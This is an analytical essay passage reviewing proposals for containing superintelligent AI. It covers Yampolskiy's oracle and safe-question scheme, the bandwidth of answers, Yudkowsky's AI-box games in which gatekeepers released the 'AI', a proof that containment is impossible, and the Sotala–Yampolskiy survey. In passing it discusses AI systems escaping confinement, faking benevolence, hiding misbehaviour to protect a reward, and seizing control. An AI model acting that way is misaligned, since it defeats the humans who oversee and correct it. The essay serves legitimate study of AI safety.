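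The claim that the AI can only speed up progress holds for the worst case, which is six years with or without it, but not for the average. A scientist who trusts an AI that is always wrong loses a year and a half on average compared with guessing. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so that delay would change the outcome for many of them. If the scientist knew that the AI was usually wrong, they could solve the problem by doing the opposite of what it advised, so the danger comes from an AI that people trust by mistake.

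Requiring equal odds also limits the damage from bad advice, because the advice then has no good judgment to displace. Suppose the scientist is already 90 percent sure of one cure. Trying that one first gives an average wait of 3.3 years, and following an AI that is always wrong adds 2.7 years to that. When the odds are equal, following the same AI adds only 1.5 years.

The gain in the example is small. Two teams working in parallel would have the cure in three years without any AI, so a perfect answer only saves the cost of the second team. The scheme is more useful with more options, as in the following table. The table again assumes that exactly one option works, each takes three years to test, and people test them one after another.

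| Options | Bits in one answer | Average wait by guessing | Longest wait | Wait if the AI is always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 4 | 2 | 7.5 years | 12 years | 3 years |
| 8 | 3 | 13.5 years | 24 years | 3 years |
| 16 | 4 | 25.5 years | 48 years | 3 years |

With n options, the AI beats guessing if it is right more than one time in n. A wrong answer adds a year and a half on average regardless of the number of options, because it wastes one test and removes one option from the list. Consulting the AI is therefore considerably more worthwhile when the list is longer. This supports Yampolskiy's scheme, although he limited the AI to two options.

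### How much an answer can carry

The second column of the table follows from the definition of a bit. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, two bits distinguish four and three bits distinguish eight, so an answer chosen from n options carries at most log2(n) bits. An AI that can only reply "A" or "B" therefore conveys at most one bit per answer, no matter how intelligent it is.

But the bits add up over questions. If people ask k questions with n options each, the answers together carry k × log2(n) bits. A thousand two-option questions carry a thousand bits, enough for 125 characters of ordinary text. Experts who review one question at a time would see only a single bit each time, so a useful limit has to apply to the total. Lampson's rule against memory would help, because an AI that has forgotten its earlier answers finds it harder to build on them. Yampolskiy does not include that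 rule in his 2011 summary, and it would also prevent the AI from learning from one question to the next.

Yampolskiy and Fox widened the channel in the 2012 rewrite, perhaps unintentionally, by writing that the AI's answer needs one bit per proposed option instead of one bit in all. For the two cures, the AI can now say yes or no to each, so its answer takes two bits and there are four possible replies. For sixteen options, the answer takes sixteen bits instead of four, which allows 65,536 possible replies instead of sixteen.

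These figures cover only the legitimate channel. Yampolskiy and Fox concede that complete physical isolation is impossible, because a running machine always interacts slightly with its surroundings. Limiting the answers therefore does not help solve Lampson's problem of finding every covert channel.

### Finding an answer and verifying one

The 2012 rewrite also changes the definition of a safe question. The 2011 definition required that a human be able to find the answer, while the 2012 definition requires predefined options and an answer that a human can verify.

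Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. If somebody multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes only the product, a home computer can check a proposed pair of factors in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors of a 600-digit product. A question about those factors is safe by the 2012 definition but not by the 2011 one. The difference matters because Yampolskiy's argument for safety depended on people being able to find the answer themselves, in which case the AI only saves them time. When people could only have checked the answer, the AI may give them something they would never have had, which makes it far more useful but also means that it can change the outcome.

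When the list is short, requiring predefined options removes most of the difference between finding an answer and verifying it, because anyone who can verify each of two cures can find the right one by verifying both. But a list can be fixed in advance and still be too long for anyone to go through, like the list of all 300-digit numbers. Yampolskiy and Fox argue that the question about the cures is safe because a human developed the solution, so it cannot be a ruse. This is true of two cures that the scientist designed, but it would not be true of an entry in a list that nobody had read.

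A check also covers only what people test for. Multiplying two proposed factors of a number shows conclusively whether they are correct, but a clinical trial that shows whether a drug shrinks tumours may miss an effect that nobody thought to measure. "Verify" is therefore a vague standard in medicine, where Yampolskiy and Fox apply it, although it is clear in mathematics.

Yampolskiy proposes that a group of trained AI safety engineers who know the design of the AI and its box decide which questions qualify. They might also need training in computer psychology, a profession that he says does not exist, and in artimetrics, his own speciality. Yampolskiy and Fox add that such a review cannot guarantee safety, because an AI that surpasses human intelligence can outwit the reviewers. It would reduce the risk mainly while the AI was still below the human level.

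### The case against the box

The objections to confinement share the idea that a mind far superior to its keepers' may find a way around limits that seem sound to them. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the word "singularity", argued in 1993 that confinement was intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoner would have a year to think for every half minute the masters had. Vinge's argument is about speed, so it applies even if the prisoner is no cleverer than the masters. It is weaker for a machine that may only pick "A" or "B", because more time to think does not give the machine more options.

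Chalmers is just as pessimistic about an AI far beyond the human level: "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will". In support, he cites a series of games that Yudkowsky began in 2002, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and another person played a gatekeeper who could release it. They talked by text for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky could not offer the gatekeeper anything of value in the real world. Both gatekeepers in 2002 let him out, although they had said beforehand that they would not. He later played three more games for higher stakes and was let out in one.

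Yudkowsky reasoned that if a human can talk his way out, a superintelligence certainly could. Five games cannot establish much about how often this happens, since three releases in five are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The players were volunteers from a small circle of people interested in the subject, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody can study what changed the gatekeepers' minds. Yampolskiy called the games "unscientific and explicitly designed to show impossibility of confinement". The second charge is less serious, because a demonstration that something can fail has to be designed to make it fail, and a single release is enough to show that a gatekeeper who firmly intends to keep the box shut may still open it.

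Yudkowsky's AI-box games are evidence against the safety of an oracle that converses freely. They have less bearing on Yampolskiy's safe questions, because they let Yudkowsky say whatever he liked for two hours, which the scheme would not allow an AI to do. They may still bear on the scheme indirectly, since it relies on people to keep to the rules for years, when the AI could tell them far more if they relaxed the limit on its answers a little.

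Defenders of confinement compare it with prison. Some prisoners escape, but no country has closed its prisons for that reason. The comparison does show that an imperfect barrier can be worth having. But guards are about as intelligent as their prisoners, and the police catch most of those who escape. If a superintelligence escaped, it might be impossible to recapture, and that single failure could outweigh all the years of successful confinement.

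The better reply is that confinement only has to work for a while. Yampolskiy and Fox call any such strategy "a stopgap measure" that may be useful until superhuman intelligence arrives. In the abstract of the confinement paper, Yampolskiy says that his protocol "might delay" harm. In *The AI containment problem*, a later magazine essay, he says that secure long-term confinement is unlikely but that his protocol may give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. The value of the delay depends on whether anybody uses it to find one, and on what other developers do, because confining one AI does not stop somebody else from building an unconfined one.

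### Is confinement provably impossible?

Yampolskiy also pointed out that nobody had proved confinement impossible. Vinge and Chalmers had given reasons to expect failure, and Yudkowsky had given examples. Nine years after the confinement paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues offered a proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). Their proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can answer this correctly for every program and every input.

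Their proof works by contradiction. Suppose a perfect harm checker existed, meaning a program that could examine any other program and its input and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether running it would harm people. For any program T and input I, one could then write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation, where it can do no harm, and does something harmful if T stops. This new program harms people if and only if T stops on I, so the harm checker could be used to determine whether any program stops on any input. Turing proved that no method can do this, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

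Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, that its input could be as complex as the state of the world, and that its instructions include at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no checker can be right about all programs, which leaves open whether people can be right about the one they have built, the only one they need to judge. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver contest, whose winner is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. No general method can identify the winners, and when they wrote the paper, nobody had settled the contest even for machines with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration,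 the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled that case with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore solve individual cases of a problem that has no general solution, but this one took decades, and the machines were far simpler than any AI.

The proof also concerns a checker that never makes a mistake. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate method could have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. A checker that blocked every program it could not clear would stop many harmless programs but never let a harmful one through. Engineers already verify software for tasks such as train scheduling by restricting the kinds of program and input they allow. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this would help with superintelligence, because a machine working on epidemics, poverty or climate change needs an unrestricted language and information about the whole world. This is a judgment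 about what people will want from such a machine, and they do not claim to have proved it.

Their definition of containment also differs from Yampolskiy's. They call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act. A box that never lets anything out fails this test because it also blocks harmless actions. Yampolskiy's scheme limits the AI's answer to one bit whether or not the AI is harmful, so it doesn't require anyone to predict what the AI will do or solve the halting problem. The theorem is a greater difficulty for Chalmers's plan, in which people watch an AI and then decide whether to release it, although Chalmers never expected certainty from watching.

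Limiting the channel does not make Yampolskiy's scheme safe. A machine that can only answer "A" or "B" cannot perform a harmful operation itself, so one of the proof's assumptions no longer holds. But people act on the answer, and whether that does harm depends on the question they chose and how much they trust the reply.

Yampolskiy later moved toward the pessimists. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argues from evidence in several fields that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He had earlier answered the critics by saying that nobody had proved confinement impossible, but now he stressed that nobody had formally established that control was possible.

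## How the papers sorted and rated the proposals

Confinement was one of several dozen proposals for dealing with superintelligent machines that had appeared by 2011. In the Singularity Paradox paper, Yampolskiy divided them into five categories and judged each one. For the survey, he and Sotala collected many more proposals, regrouped them into three categories and listed the ones they thought most promising. Some of the proposals were Yampolskiy's own.

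### Is the Singularity Paradox a paradox?

Yampolskiy calls the fear behind most of this literature the "Singularity Paradox": "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess commonsense." In his example, a machine is ordered to "make all people happy". A person would take this to mean giving people health, wealth, loving relationships and new entertainment. The machine could instead kill everyone, which would leave no unhappy people. It could also lobotomise everyone, fix a permanent smile on every face by plastic surgery, or hand out a daily cocktail of drugs that includes cocaine and Ecstasy. Yampolskiy writes that a superintelligence would consider only which method is fastest or takes the fewest resources.

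If the order means that nobody should be unhappy, killing everyone satisfies it perfectly. If it means that there should be as many happy people as possible, killing everyone is the worst result and drugging people looks better. Both are reasonable ways to turn the order into a formula, but both permit something horrible. People make the mistake when they write the formula, so a more intelligent machine would only be better at carrying it out.

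The Singularity Paradox looks like a paradox only because "common sense" can mean either knowing what people want or acting on that knowledge. A superintelligence would surely know that its makers did not want lobotomies, but if they had built it to pursue the formula, it would have no reason to act on that knowledge. Yampolskiy lists, among the ways of denying the problem, the objection that a superintelligence must by definition have as much common sense as the average person and will "act accordingly", but he does not answer it.

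Sotala and Yampolskiy answer in their survey that an AGI could understand human values without sharing them, just as people understand one another's values and still disagree. They cite Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an AI can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. They replace the paradox with the claim that people care about so many things that every moral theory so far leaves some of them out. Following Yudkowsky, they add that leaving out a single value could be enough to cause disaster. A machine that had most human values but not the love of novelty might fill the solar system with minds that repeat one ideal experience forever.

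### Yampolskiy's five categories

The first of Yampolskiy's categories is prevention of development. In the essay "Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren", Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing the production of more powerful processors to limit the computing power available to AI. Ideally, governments would also destroy some existing processors. Yampolskiy replies that such a ban would have to be global, that no world government exists to pass or enforce it, and that some "rogue scientist" could break it anyway. This last objection is stronger against a ban on research than against a ban on chips, because a lone scientist could not build a chip factory in secret. Sotala and Yampolskiy later cite the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that processors are easy to regulate because they come from a few expensive factories. By then, Berglas had told them that he no longer thought restricting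 hardware would work.

Restricted deployment covers boxes and Oracle AI. Yampolskiy notes that an oracle could range from a system that answers every question to one that can only reply "yes", "no" or "unknown" on a single subject. He expects such restrictions to be extremely difficult to implement but thinks they may give humanity a little more time. He also recommends the area because related work on network security, computer viruses and encryption is "well funded and highly publishable", which suggests that researchers will do the work but not that it will succeed.

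Yampolskiy puts proposals to make machines obey human institutions under incorporation into society. The science-fiction writer David Brin imagined giving smart machines humanoid bodies and raising them as children. Yampolskiy answers that this would take too long and that "we all know about children who greatly disappoint their parents". He considers the whole category anthropomorphically biased, because a machine with a very different mind and no legal status or finances need not care about human ways of life. He also argues that any even slightly intelligent machine would find the loopholes in our legal, economic and ethical systems. This contradicts the 2011 engineering paper, where he relied on Hanson to argue for law-abiding machines, a proposal open to the same objection.

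Self-monitoring is a looser group that includes Yudkowsky's Friendly AI. In this proposal, a specialised "seed" AI would study human nature and work out what humanity would want given enough time and intelligence to decide, which Yudkowsky calls our coherent extrapolated volition. It would then produce a superintelligence with those goals, powerful enough to stop any rival from emerging. Yampolskiy judges the approach "very likely to work if implemented correctly", but adds that nobody knows how to implement it. The quoted judgement is close to a tautology, since a correct implementation is by definition a machine that remains friendly.

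Another proposal in this group came from the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to love people as their most basic emotion, so that they would try to make us happy and prosperous. This is almost the same as Yampolskiy's own example, the order to "make all people happy", but he doesn't connect the two or judge Hibbard's proposal separately. By the time Sotala and Yampolskiy returned to Hibbard in the survey, he had withdrawn his early proposals, having realised that a machine trained in this way could maximise its reward by altering people to be as happy as possible, even against their will.

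The last category, indirect solutions, holds nine methods that have little in common. One relies on luck, another on machines needing us for something, and a third on the idea that machines deserve to replace us. The most serious is merging with machines, either by copying a person's mind into a computer ("uploading"), as the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested, or by implanting devices in the brain, as the engineer Kevin Warwick did. Yampolskiy considers merging feasible, especially through implants, and likely to work. But he fears "a Pyrrhic victory", because we might lose our humanity while defending humankind.

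Yampolskiy judged each category by how feasible it was and, more importantly, by how likely it was to succeed if someone carried it out. Merging with machines is the only proposal he calls both feasible and likely to work, so it should rank first, but he hesitates to endorse it because of what people might lose, which neither criterion covers. Boxes do badly on feasibility and offer only short-term relief, but he favours them partly because the research would be easy to fund. In his conclusion he adds a further rule, which excludes very little, that researchers should explore any method with even a small chance of preventing an existential catastrophe unless it is likely to create significant new dangers. After reviewing "dozens of solutions from as many scientists", he concluded that "the search is just beginning".

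### Two routes to a catastrophe

Sotala and Yampolskiy define the danger more carefully. They borrow a definition of catastrophic risk as something that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale and cause ten million or more deaths. An existential risk threatens human extinction. Ten million was about one in 730 of the people alive in 2014, so a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction. They do not use this threshold in their ratings, however. Most of their arguments concern machines that take control or wipe people out, and they do not discuss how to rate a measure that would prevent extinction but still allow ten million deaths.

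They then describe two routes to a catastrophe, one of them gradual. Companies automate work because machines do it more cheaply, faster or with fewer errors, but narrow AI often needs an expensive redesign for each new task. An AGI could learn new tasks without one, which would make automation much more profitable. More and more decisions would pass to machines, as in the Kaczynski passage that Yampolskiy quoted in 2011, until people could no longer replace the machines.

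Sotala and Yampolskiy also explain how people could lose their means of living, which Yampolskiy had not done in 2011. They quote the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it no longer paid for their feed. The comparison works for wages, but Hanson's retirees, unlike the horses, have property to live on. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that much cleverer machines could trick people out of their property through a series of legal trades.

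The other route is sudden and has three versions. In the first, computers become powerful enough to run AGI before anyone has the software, so once it exists, its owners can run thousands or millions of copies. In the second, AGIs design faster computers, run on them, and then design the next generation in less time. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. Sotala and Yampolskiy call it a "hard takeoff" if an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less, and a "soft takeoff" if people have time to keep intervening.

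The first version is uncertain because estimates of the human brain's computing capacity vary widely. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite published estimates from 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 reached 10^16. At face value, that machine could already have run anywhere from a tenth of a human mind to a hundred minds at human speed. They add that the brain and supercomputer figures are not directly comparable.

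They also warn that a slow start may give false reassurance. If machines do half of the research instantly, research as a whole goes only twice as fast, because people still have to do the other half. If the human share then falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, they write, research could become ninety-nine times faster. Amdahl's law, the rule about bottlenecks that they cite, gives a factor of fifty for that step, which is still abrupt enough to support their point.

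### Three categories

The survey groups proposals by where the safeguard acts. Societal proposals concern what people and governments do, including doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing human abilities and giving up the technology. The other two categories, which match Chalmers's division, are external constraints, such as confinement or policing by other AGIs, and internal constraints, such as the AGI's goals. This is tidier than Yampolskiy's earlier scheme, in which the indirect solutions were mostly proposals that did not fit elsewhere.

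Goertzel's plan for a global guardian AI moved to a different category as a result. Yampolskiy had put it under prevention, because its job was to stop others from building dangerous technology, and suggested that it might be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey puts it under internal design, because its makers would have to give it precisely the right goals before it took control. The two were also less critical of the plan, which they thought had promise, though they could not tell whether anyone could make it work.

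They add that a proposal needs some way to ensure that nearly all AGIs are either safe or unable to do much harm, because making only some AGIs safe is not enough. They call this requirement "frequently forgotten". It strongly influences their ratings and is one reason they do not rely on confinement alone.

They reject doing nothing by comparing AGI with asteroids. If an asteroid capable of threatening civilisation strikes once in 100,000 years, the chance of a strike in the next century is about 0.1 percent, and people still think the problem worth studying. They consider AGI within a century much more likely than that. The comparison supports some spending on research, but it doesn't show which proposal to study. Integrating AGIs into society fails as a proposal because it needs a soft takeoff and trustworthy AGIs to enforce the rules against the others, so somebody would already have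 to know how to build a safe one.

### What they favoured for the medium term

In their introduction, Sotala and Yampolskiy name five approaches as the most promising for the medium term: regulation, merging with machines, confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. They are less enthusiastic in their conclusion, where they write that confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses "would have promise", while regulation and human enhancement "could also help to somewhat reduce" the risk.

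Regulation could mean review boards, which Yampolskiy had proposed, or a treaty. Under Grant Wilson's proposed treaty, a body of experts would decide when there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research, and states would then have to regulate it or even temporarily prohibit it. Sotala and Yampolskiy see serious obstacles. Nobody can draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI, secret development would be easier than with nuclear weapons, and a country that held back might encourage others to hurry. They support regulation anyway, because they think an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes and because governments have successfully regulated many technologies across borders.

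They give no examples to support this last reason, and it is in tension with their rejection of outright bans. They reject bans because nobody has ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI. But the well-known successes of international control involve particular weapons and chemicals, so the same lack of precedent also counts against regulation, though less strongly.

Merging with machines now mainly means uploading. An uploaded mind would have no slow biological part to limit it, and researchers could record and alter all of its activity. If uploading came before AGI, a trusted team of researchers could be uploaded and run at many times human speed, which would give them far more time to solve the safety problem. But Sotala and Yampolskiy admit that research on uploading might produce AGI first. A population of uploads might also evolve in unpleasant ways, because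 minds willing to be copied and deleted would do more of the work and so multiply. Sotala and Yampolskiy think AGIs would eventually overtake uploads, so uploading could at best reduce the head start AGIs would otherwise have.

They favour confinement because a project that developed AGI unexpectedly would probably not have prepared for it, and its AGI might still be limited enough to confine. They suggest developing cheap confinement software that any team could install, but worry that teams would install it and believe they had done their duty.

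"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" calls an Oracle AI "a useful stepping stone" toward safe AGIs that act freely, and gives two main reasons why it cannot be more than that. The first is that its owners would be tempted to let it act. Stock-trading programs already made decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade, and the American military was planning to have its operators supervise a robot's use of force instead of approving it. The second is that people who keep the final decision may stop using it. The paper cites a discussion of APACHE, a program that advises doctors, whose recommendations might become hard to challenge as the profession came to trust them.

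The trading and military examples depend on speed. Someone asking an oracle which of two cancer cures to test first has no rival acting within milliseconds, so the pressure would be weaker. The APACHE example is more worrying for Yampolskiy's safe questions, because those go to this kind of expert.

Motivational weaknesses are features that make an AGI easier to control without improving its values. One is a goal that is easy to satisfy. Suppose an AGI receives 99 points for cooperating, 100 for a successful revolt and nothing for a failed one. It would revolt only if it were more than 99 percent sure of winning. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that such an AGI might also hide its misbehaviour to keep people from cutting off its reward. Another weakness is a high discount rate, which makes the AGI care little about the future. An AGI that halved the value of everything for each day of delay would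 value a benefit a month away at about a billionth of an immediate one. It would have little reason to plan a distant takeover, but it would discount a disaster a month away just as heavily.

### What they favoured for the long term

None of these measures would make a freely acting superintelligence safe, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think that people will eventually need to guarantee the safety of such machines. Their first choice is value learning, in which designers would give the AGI a range of possibilities for what people might want, rather than a fixed description, and have it find the best match from evidence such as people's behaviour.

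A household robot might be 40 percent sure that its owner wants the floor vacuumed at seven in the morning and 60 percent sure that the owner wants quiet. If vacuuming earns 1 point in the first case and loses 5 in the second, its expected value is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 5, or −2.6, so the robot waits. If it then sees the owner vacuuming at seven every day and becomes 95 percent sure, the expected value rises to 0.7 and it starts vacuuming. A machine with a fixed order to "make all people happy" lacks this uncertainty about what people want, so it has no such reason to wait.

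But behaviour is poor evidence of what people value. A drug addict may take a drug while wishing not to want it, and a robot that watched the addict would learn to fetch more. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore turn to what people would want after reflection. Their main example is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which they find hard to specify because one version would seem to require a model of everyone on Earth and of how their values would change as they talked to one another and grew wiser. Even if an AGI eventually had enough computing power for this, it would have to behave safely before it finished.

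They also consider an approach by Goertzel and Joel Pitt in which people and AGIs explore possible futures together. It builds on a method that people with opposing views used to help end apartheid in South Africa. The approach would need far less computing, but it would take more time than a hard takeoff allows, and requiring complete consensus would let anyone who stood to lose block the result. They rank value learning first despite its difficulties because, of the approaches that begin from an explicit account of ethics, it is the only one that seems to them to respect the complexity of human values.

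Their other long-term candidate is an AGI that works like a human mind and learns values as people do. They expect it to be less reliable than a value learner but easier to build, because designers could copy mechanisms from the brain. A small departure from the human pattern might produce values that most people would find repugnant. Even an exact copy would inherit human weaknesses, such as the tendency to abuse power, and a less human design might outcompete it.

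Sotala and Yampolskiy want formal verification whatever the design, the kind of proof Yampolskiy had demanded in his grand challenge. They call it the only way to be highly confident that a system is safe, though it might be impossible. They cite a warning from cryptography, where attackers broke protocols that researchers had correctly proved secure, because the proofs made assumptions that did not match how the protocols worked in practice.

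### Four proposals in both papers

| Proposal | Singularity Paradox paper | Survey | Reasons for the survey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Prevention: a global ban on AI research or faster processors "will not work" | Societal: among the most promising for the medium term, except for bans | An arms race would be one of the worst outcomes, and other technologies offer precedents |
| Merging with machines | Indirect: feasible and likely to work, but perhaps a "Pyrrhic victory" | Societal: among the most promising for the medium term, mainly through uploading | Uploads could buy time and reduce the initial advantage of AGIs |
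| Oracle AI | Restricted deployment: may give short-term relief | Internal design: a stepping stone for the medium term | Safer than a free AGI, but its owners would be tempted to let it act |
| Friendly AI, later value learning | Self-monitoring: very likely to work, but nobody knows how to build it | Internal design: the most reliable long-term approach, if anyone can make it work | It takes account of the complexity of human values |

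Regulation seems to go from hopeless to promising because the papers rate different proposals. Yampolskiy dismissed a worldwide ban in the Singularity Paradox paper, and he and Sotala dismiss it again in their survey, where they support regulation short of a permanent ban. Yampolskiy had already proposed review boards in the 2011 engineering paper, though he left them out of the Singularity Paradox paper.

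The verdict on merging did change. In 2011, Yampolskiy worried that people would lose their humanity, making merging a Pyrrhic victory. The survey discusses at length how uploads might come to differ from us, but remains agnostic about changes in human values that are not obviously catastrophic. That left less to set against the advantages of uploading. The survey also prefers uploads to implants, the option Yampolskiy had thought more feasible. Neither change rested on new evidence that either technology would work.

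The survey classifies oracle AI, a machine designed only to answer questions, as a case of internal constraints, as Chalmers did in 2010. Yampolskiy had grouped it with boxes. Its rating stayed about the same.

The change from Friendly AI to value learning is also smaller than it looks. Sotala and Yampolskiy use "friendly AI" only for Yudkowsky's own proposal and "safe AGI" for the general aim. They group Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition under value learning with work by others, including Hibbard, who had criticised it. This made the idea less dependent on one writer. But both papers conclude that the approach would work if anyone knew how to build it, and the Institute's central idea still came first on the long-term list.

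### How they chose the proposals and rated them

Yampolskiy writes that he covered some of the "most prominent and frequently suggested" approaches, but he does not explain how he found them or measured their prominence. Some came from journals and many from blogs and personal websites, which was reasonable because much of the discussion took place on those sites. Others came from fiction. He takes the idea of limiting how intelligent an AI may become from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, and the idea that machines might need our body heat from the film *The Matrix*. He also mentions "peer-reviewed experiments" that supposedly show human consciousness affecting random number generators, and suggests that machines might want this power. For these he cites the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, which publishes work on parapsychology and other fringe subjects. Yampolskiy calls the idea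 that machines will need us highly speculative, but he does not question the experiments.

The survey is much more thorough. Sotala, who did the vast majority of the work, wrote that it had over 250 references and should include every major kind of proposal, though not every example. He and Yampolskiy say they left out most machine ethics that deals only with narrow AI, including most of the work on military robots. They also thank many of the people whose ideas they discuss, such as Goertzel, Hibbard and Hanson, for comments. These comments probably made the descriptions more accurate, and without them the two would probably not have learned that Berglas had changed his mind. But Sotala and Yampolskiy do not report how they searched, so nobody can repeat the search or tell whether the proposals they missed differ from those they found.

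The ratings are harder to check than the coverage. Yampolskiy had stated two criteria and then departed from them. Sotala and Yampolskiy state no criteria at the outset, but they end each group of proposals with a section headed "our view", which makes clear that the judgments are their own, and a reader can work out most of their standards from the arguments. In *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, the LessWrong post that introduced an early draft, Sotala said that the comments on the proposals came from "an SI-ish point of view", meaning the Institute's. The journal version omits this warning. Yampolskiy was also rating his own confinement protocol and review boards. Both belong to groups on the recommended list, although the comments on each are cautious.

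Stricter methods were available. Medical researchers had a reporting standard for systematic reviews by 2009, and the software engineer Barbara Kitchenham had adapted such reviews for her field in 2004. A systematic reviewer writes down the question and the rules for including sources before starting, lists the databases and search terms, and records how many sources were excluded and why. Two people then judge each source separately and report how often they agreed. The method works best for pooling experiments, and there were no experiments on AGI to pool. The search procedure would still have applied, though the rules would have had to admit blogs and unpublished essays.

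The survey's arguments imply at least four questions that its authors could have asked about every proposal: whether anyone can carry it out, whether it would hold against a superintelligence, whether it still helps if other developers ignore it, and whether it survives a hard takeoff. According to the survey, confinement is feasible but would not hold against a superintelligence or help if other developers ignored it. Value learning may not be feasible, but it is the best hope for holding against a superintelligence. Two people with no proposal of their own on the list could have scored every proposal on these questions, and readers could then have weighted the questions themselves to make their own ranking.

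## How the argument changed when an Institute associate joined

In the 2011 engineering paper, Yampolskiy wanted machines that obey the law and leave moral questions to people. In the later survey, he and Sotala ranked machines that learn human values first among the long-term approaches. Most of that shift had already happened in the 2012 paper he wrote with Fox, a research associate of the Institute. Yampolskiy and Fox call it an expanded version of the 2011 paper. It keeps the earlier paper's order of topics and many of its sentences but reverses several of its conclusions.

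### The two texts side by side

| Passage | Yampolskiy, 2011 | Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the new field | "scientific work aimed at creating safe machines" | "defining goal systems that help humanity, and then preserving those goals" |
| What machines should be | "inherently safe and law abiding" | "inherently stable and safe" |
| Hanson on law in the age of superior robots | "As Robin Hanson has elegantly put it" | "This extrapolation is incorrect, at least if those minds are non-anthropomorphic" |
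| Safety under self-improvement | A mechanism "still functional after thousands of generations" | The same demand, but "the AI must want to cooperate" |
| AGI research | "should be considered unethical" | Unethical "without careful safety design in advance" |
| Why people might die out | AGI makes humankind "unnecessary and so subject to extinction" | "if our most basic resources are lost to AIs outcompeting us" |
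| Machines judging people | Never | Never, "unless we are confident, preferably with mathematical certainty" |
| Robot rights | "a definite 'no'" | No, "unless such mind children have those characteristics that give humans status" |
| Pain | "machines can't feel pain" | Machines "should not feel suffering and pain" |
| Samuel Butler's 1863 article on machines | "Every machine of every sort should be destroyed" | "we are ourselves creating our own successors" |

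The biggest change is in the first row, as the two abstracts confirm. The 2011 abstract rejects letting machines make ethical decisions and proposes safety engineering instead. The 2012 abstract also rejects attempts to make AI safe by constraining its behaviour, and bases safety engineering on "maximizing for what humans value". A machine that did this would have to weigh human values against each other, the kind of moral judgment Yampolskiy had not wanted machines to make. The new title drops the phrase "a wrong approach". Yet the rewrite still contains the confinement scheme, which is a constraint on behaviour.

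Some of the changes repair faults in the earlier paper. Yampolskiy had not explained why unnecessary people would die out. Yampolskiy and Fox explain that people need matter and energy to live, and that a far stronger machine with other goals would use up both. They also remove his contradiction about machine suffering by arguing that whether a machine can suffer depends on its design, and that designers should choose one that can't. This leaves no reason to refuse machines rights outright.

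Yampolskiy and Fox support the new condition on AGI research with a precedent, the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists drew up rules for experiments that move genes between species. The rules set standards for laboratory containment and prohibited a few experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Yampolskiy and Fox write that scientists have largely kept to them despite the temptation to get ahead by breaking them. Asilomar suits the 2012 position better than the 2011 one, because the biologists allowed most research to continue under safeguards. The precedent is less reassuring about AI, because biologists could say which organisms were dangerous and what a sealed laboratory was for, whereas nobody in 2012 could say what "careful safety design" for an AGI would consist of.

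One change for the worse was in the treatment of Kaczynski's warning about creeping dependence on machines. Yampolskiy cited the warning as support in 2011. Yampolskiy and Fox quote the same passage but object that it assumes machines that want to dominate, even though Kaczynski says in the quoted lines that he is not suggesting the machines "would willfully seize power".

### Why a superior machine might ignore the law

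Yampolskiy and Fox accept Hanson's view of the early period. They say law and trade may be enough as long as AIs have near-human intelligence and perhaps humanlike minds. They quote his view of the later period, when robots far surpass people, but reject it. They leave out his conclusion, which Yampolskiy had quoted in 2011, that a shared law matters more than agreement on values.

They consider why a machine might obey the law. Punishment will not deter a machine that can evade monitoring and resist arrest. Trade gives it no incentive if people have nothing it needs. The state described by the philosopher Thomas Hobbes keeps the peace by being stronger than any of its subjects, so it can't control a subject stronger than itself.

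The remaining argument concerns reputation. The philosopher David Gauthier argued that people who are firmly disposed to keep promises benefit because others can then risk cooperating with them. An AI might benefit even more, since it could publish its source code for inspection. Yampolskiy and Fox cite J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who wrote on machine morality, for the hope that weak early AIs might adopt benevolent dispositions that people could keep verifying as the AIs grew stronger. They reply that a machine could gain still more by faking benevolence. If it learns to deceive faster than people learn to check, the appearance of goodwill does more harm than good.

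Their argument is convincing for a single machine stronger than everyone else combined. Hanson, however, imagined many robots that use the law to keep the peace among themselves, and in such a society a robot that robbed people might have to answer to the other robots. Yampolskiy and Fox took up this case in a companion chapter on AGI and the human mental model, written for a Springer volume about the singularity. They concede that superintelligences of roughly equal ability would have reasons to cooperate, but they think such equality is unlikely because the range of possible ability is so wide. They also expect that a machine that improved itself fast enough would suppress its rivals.

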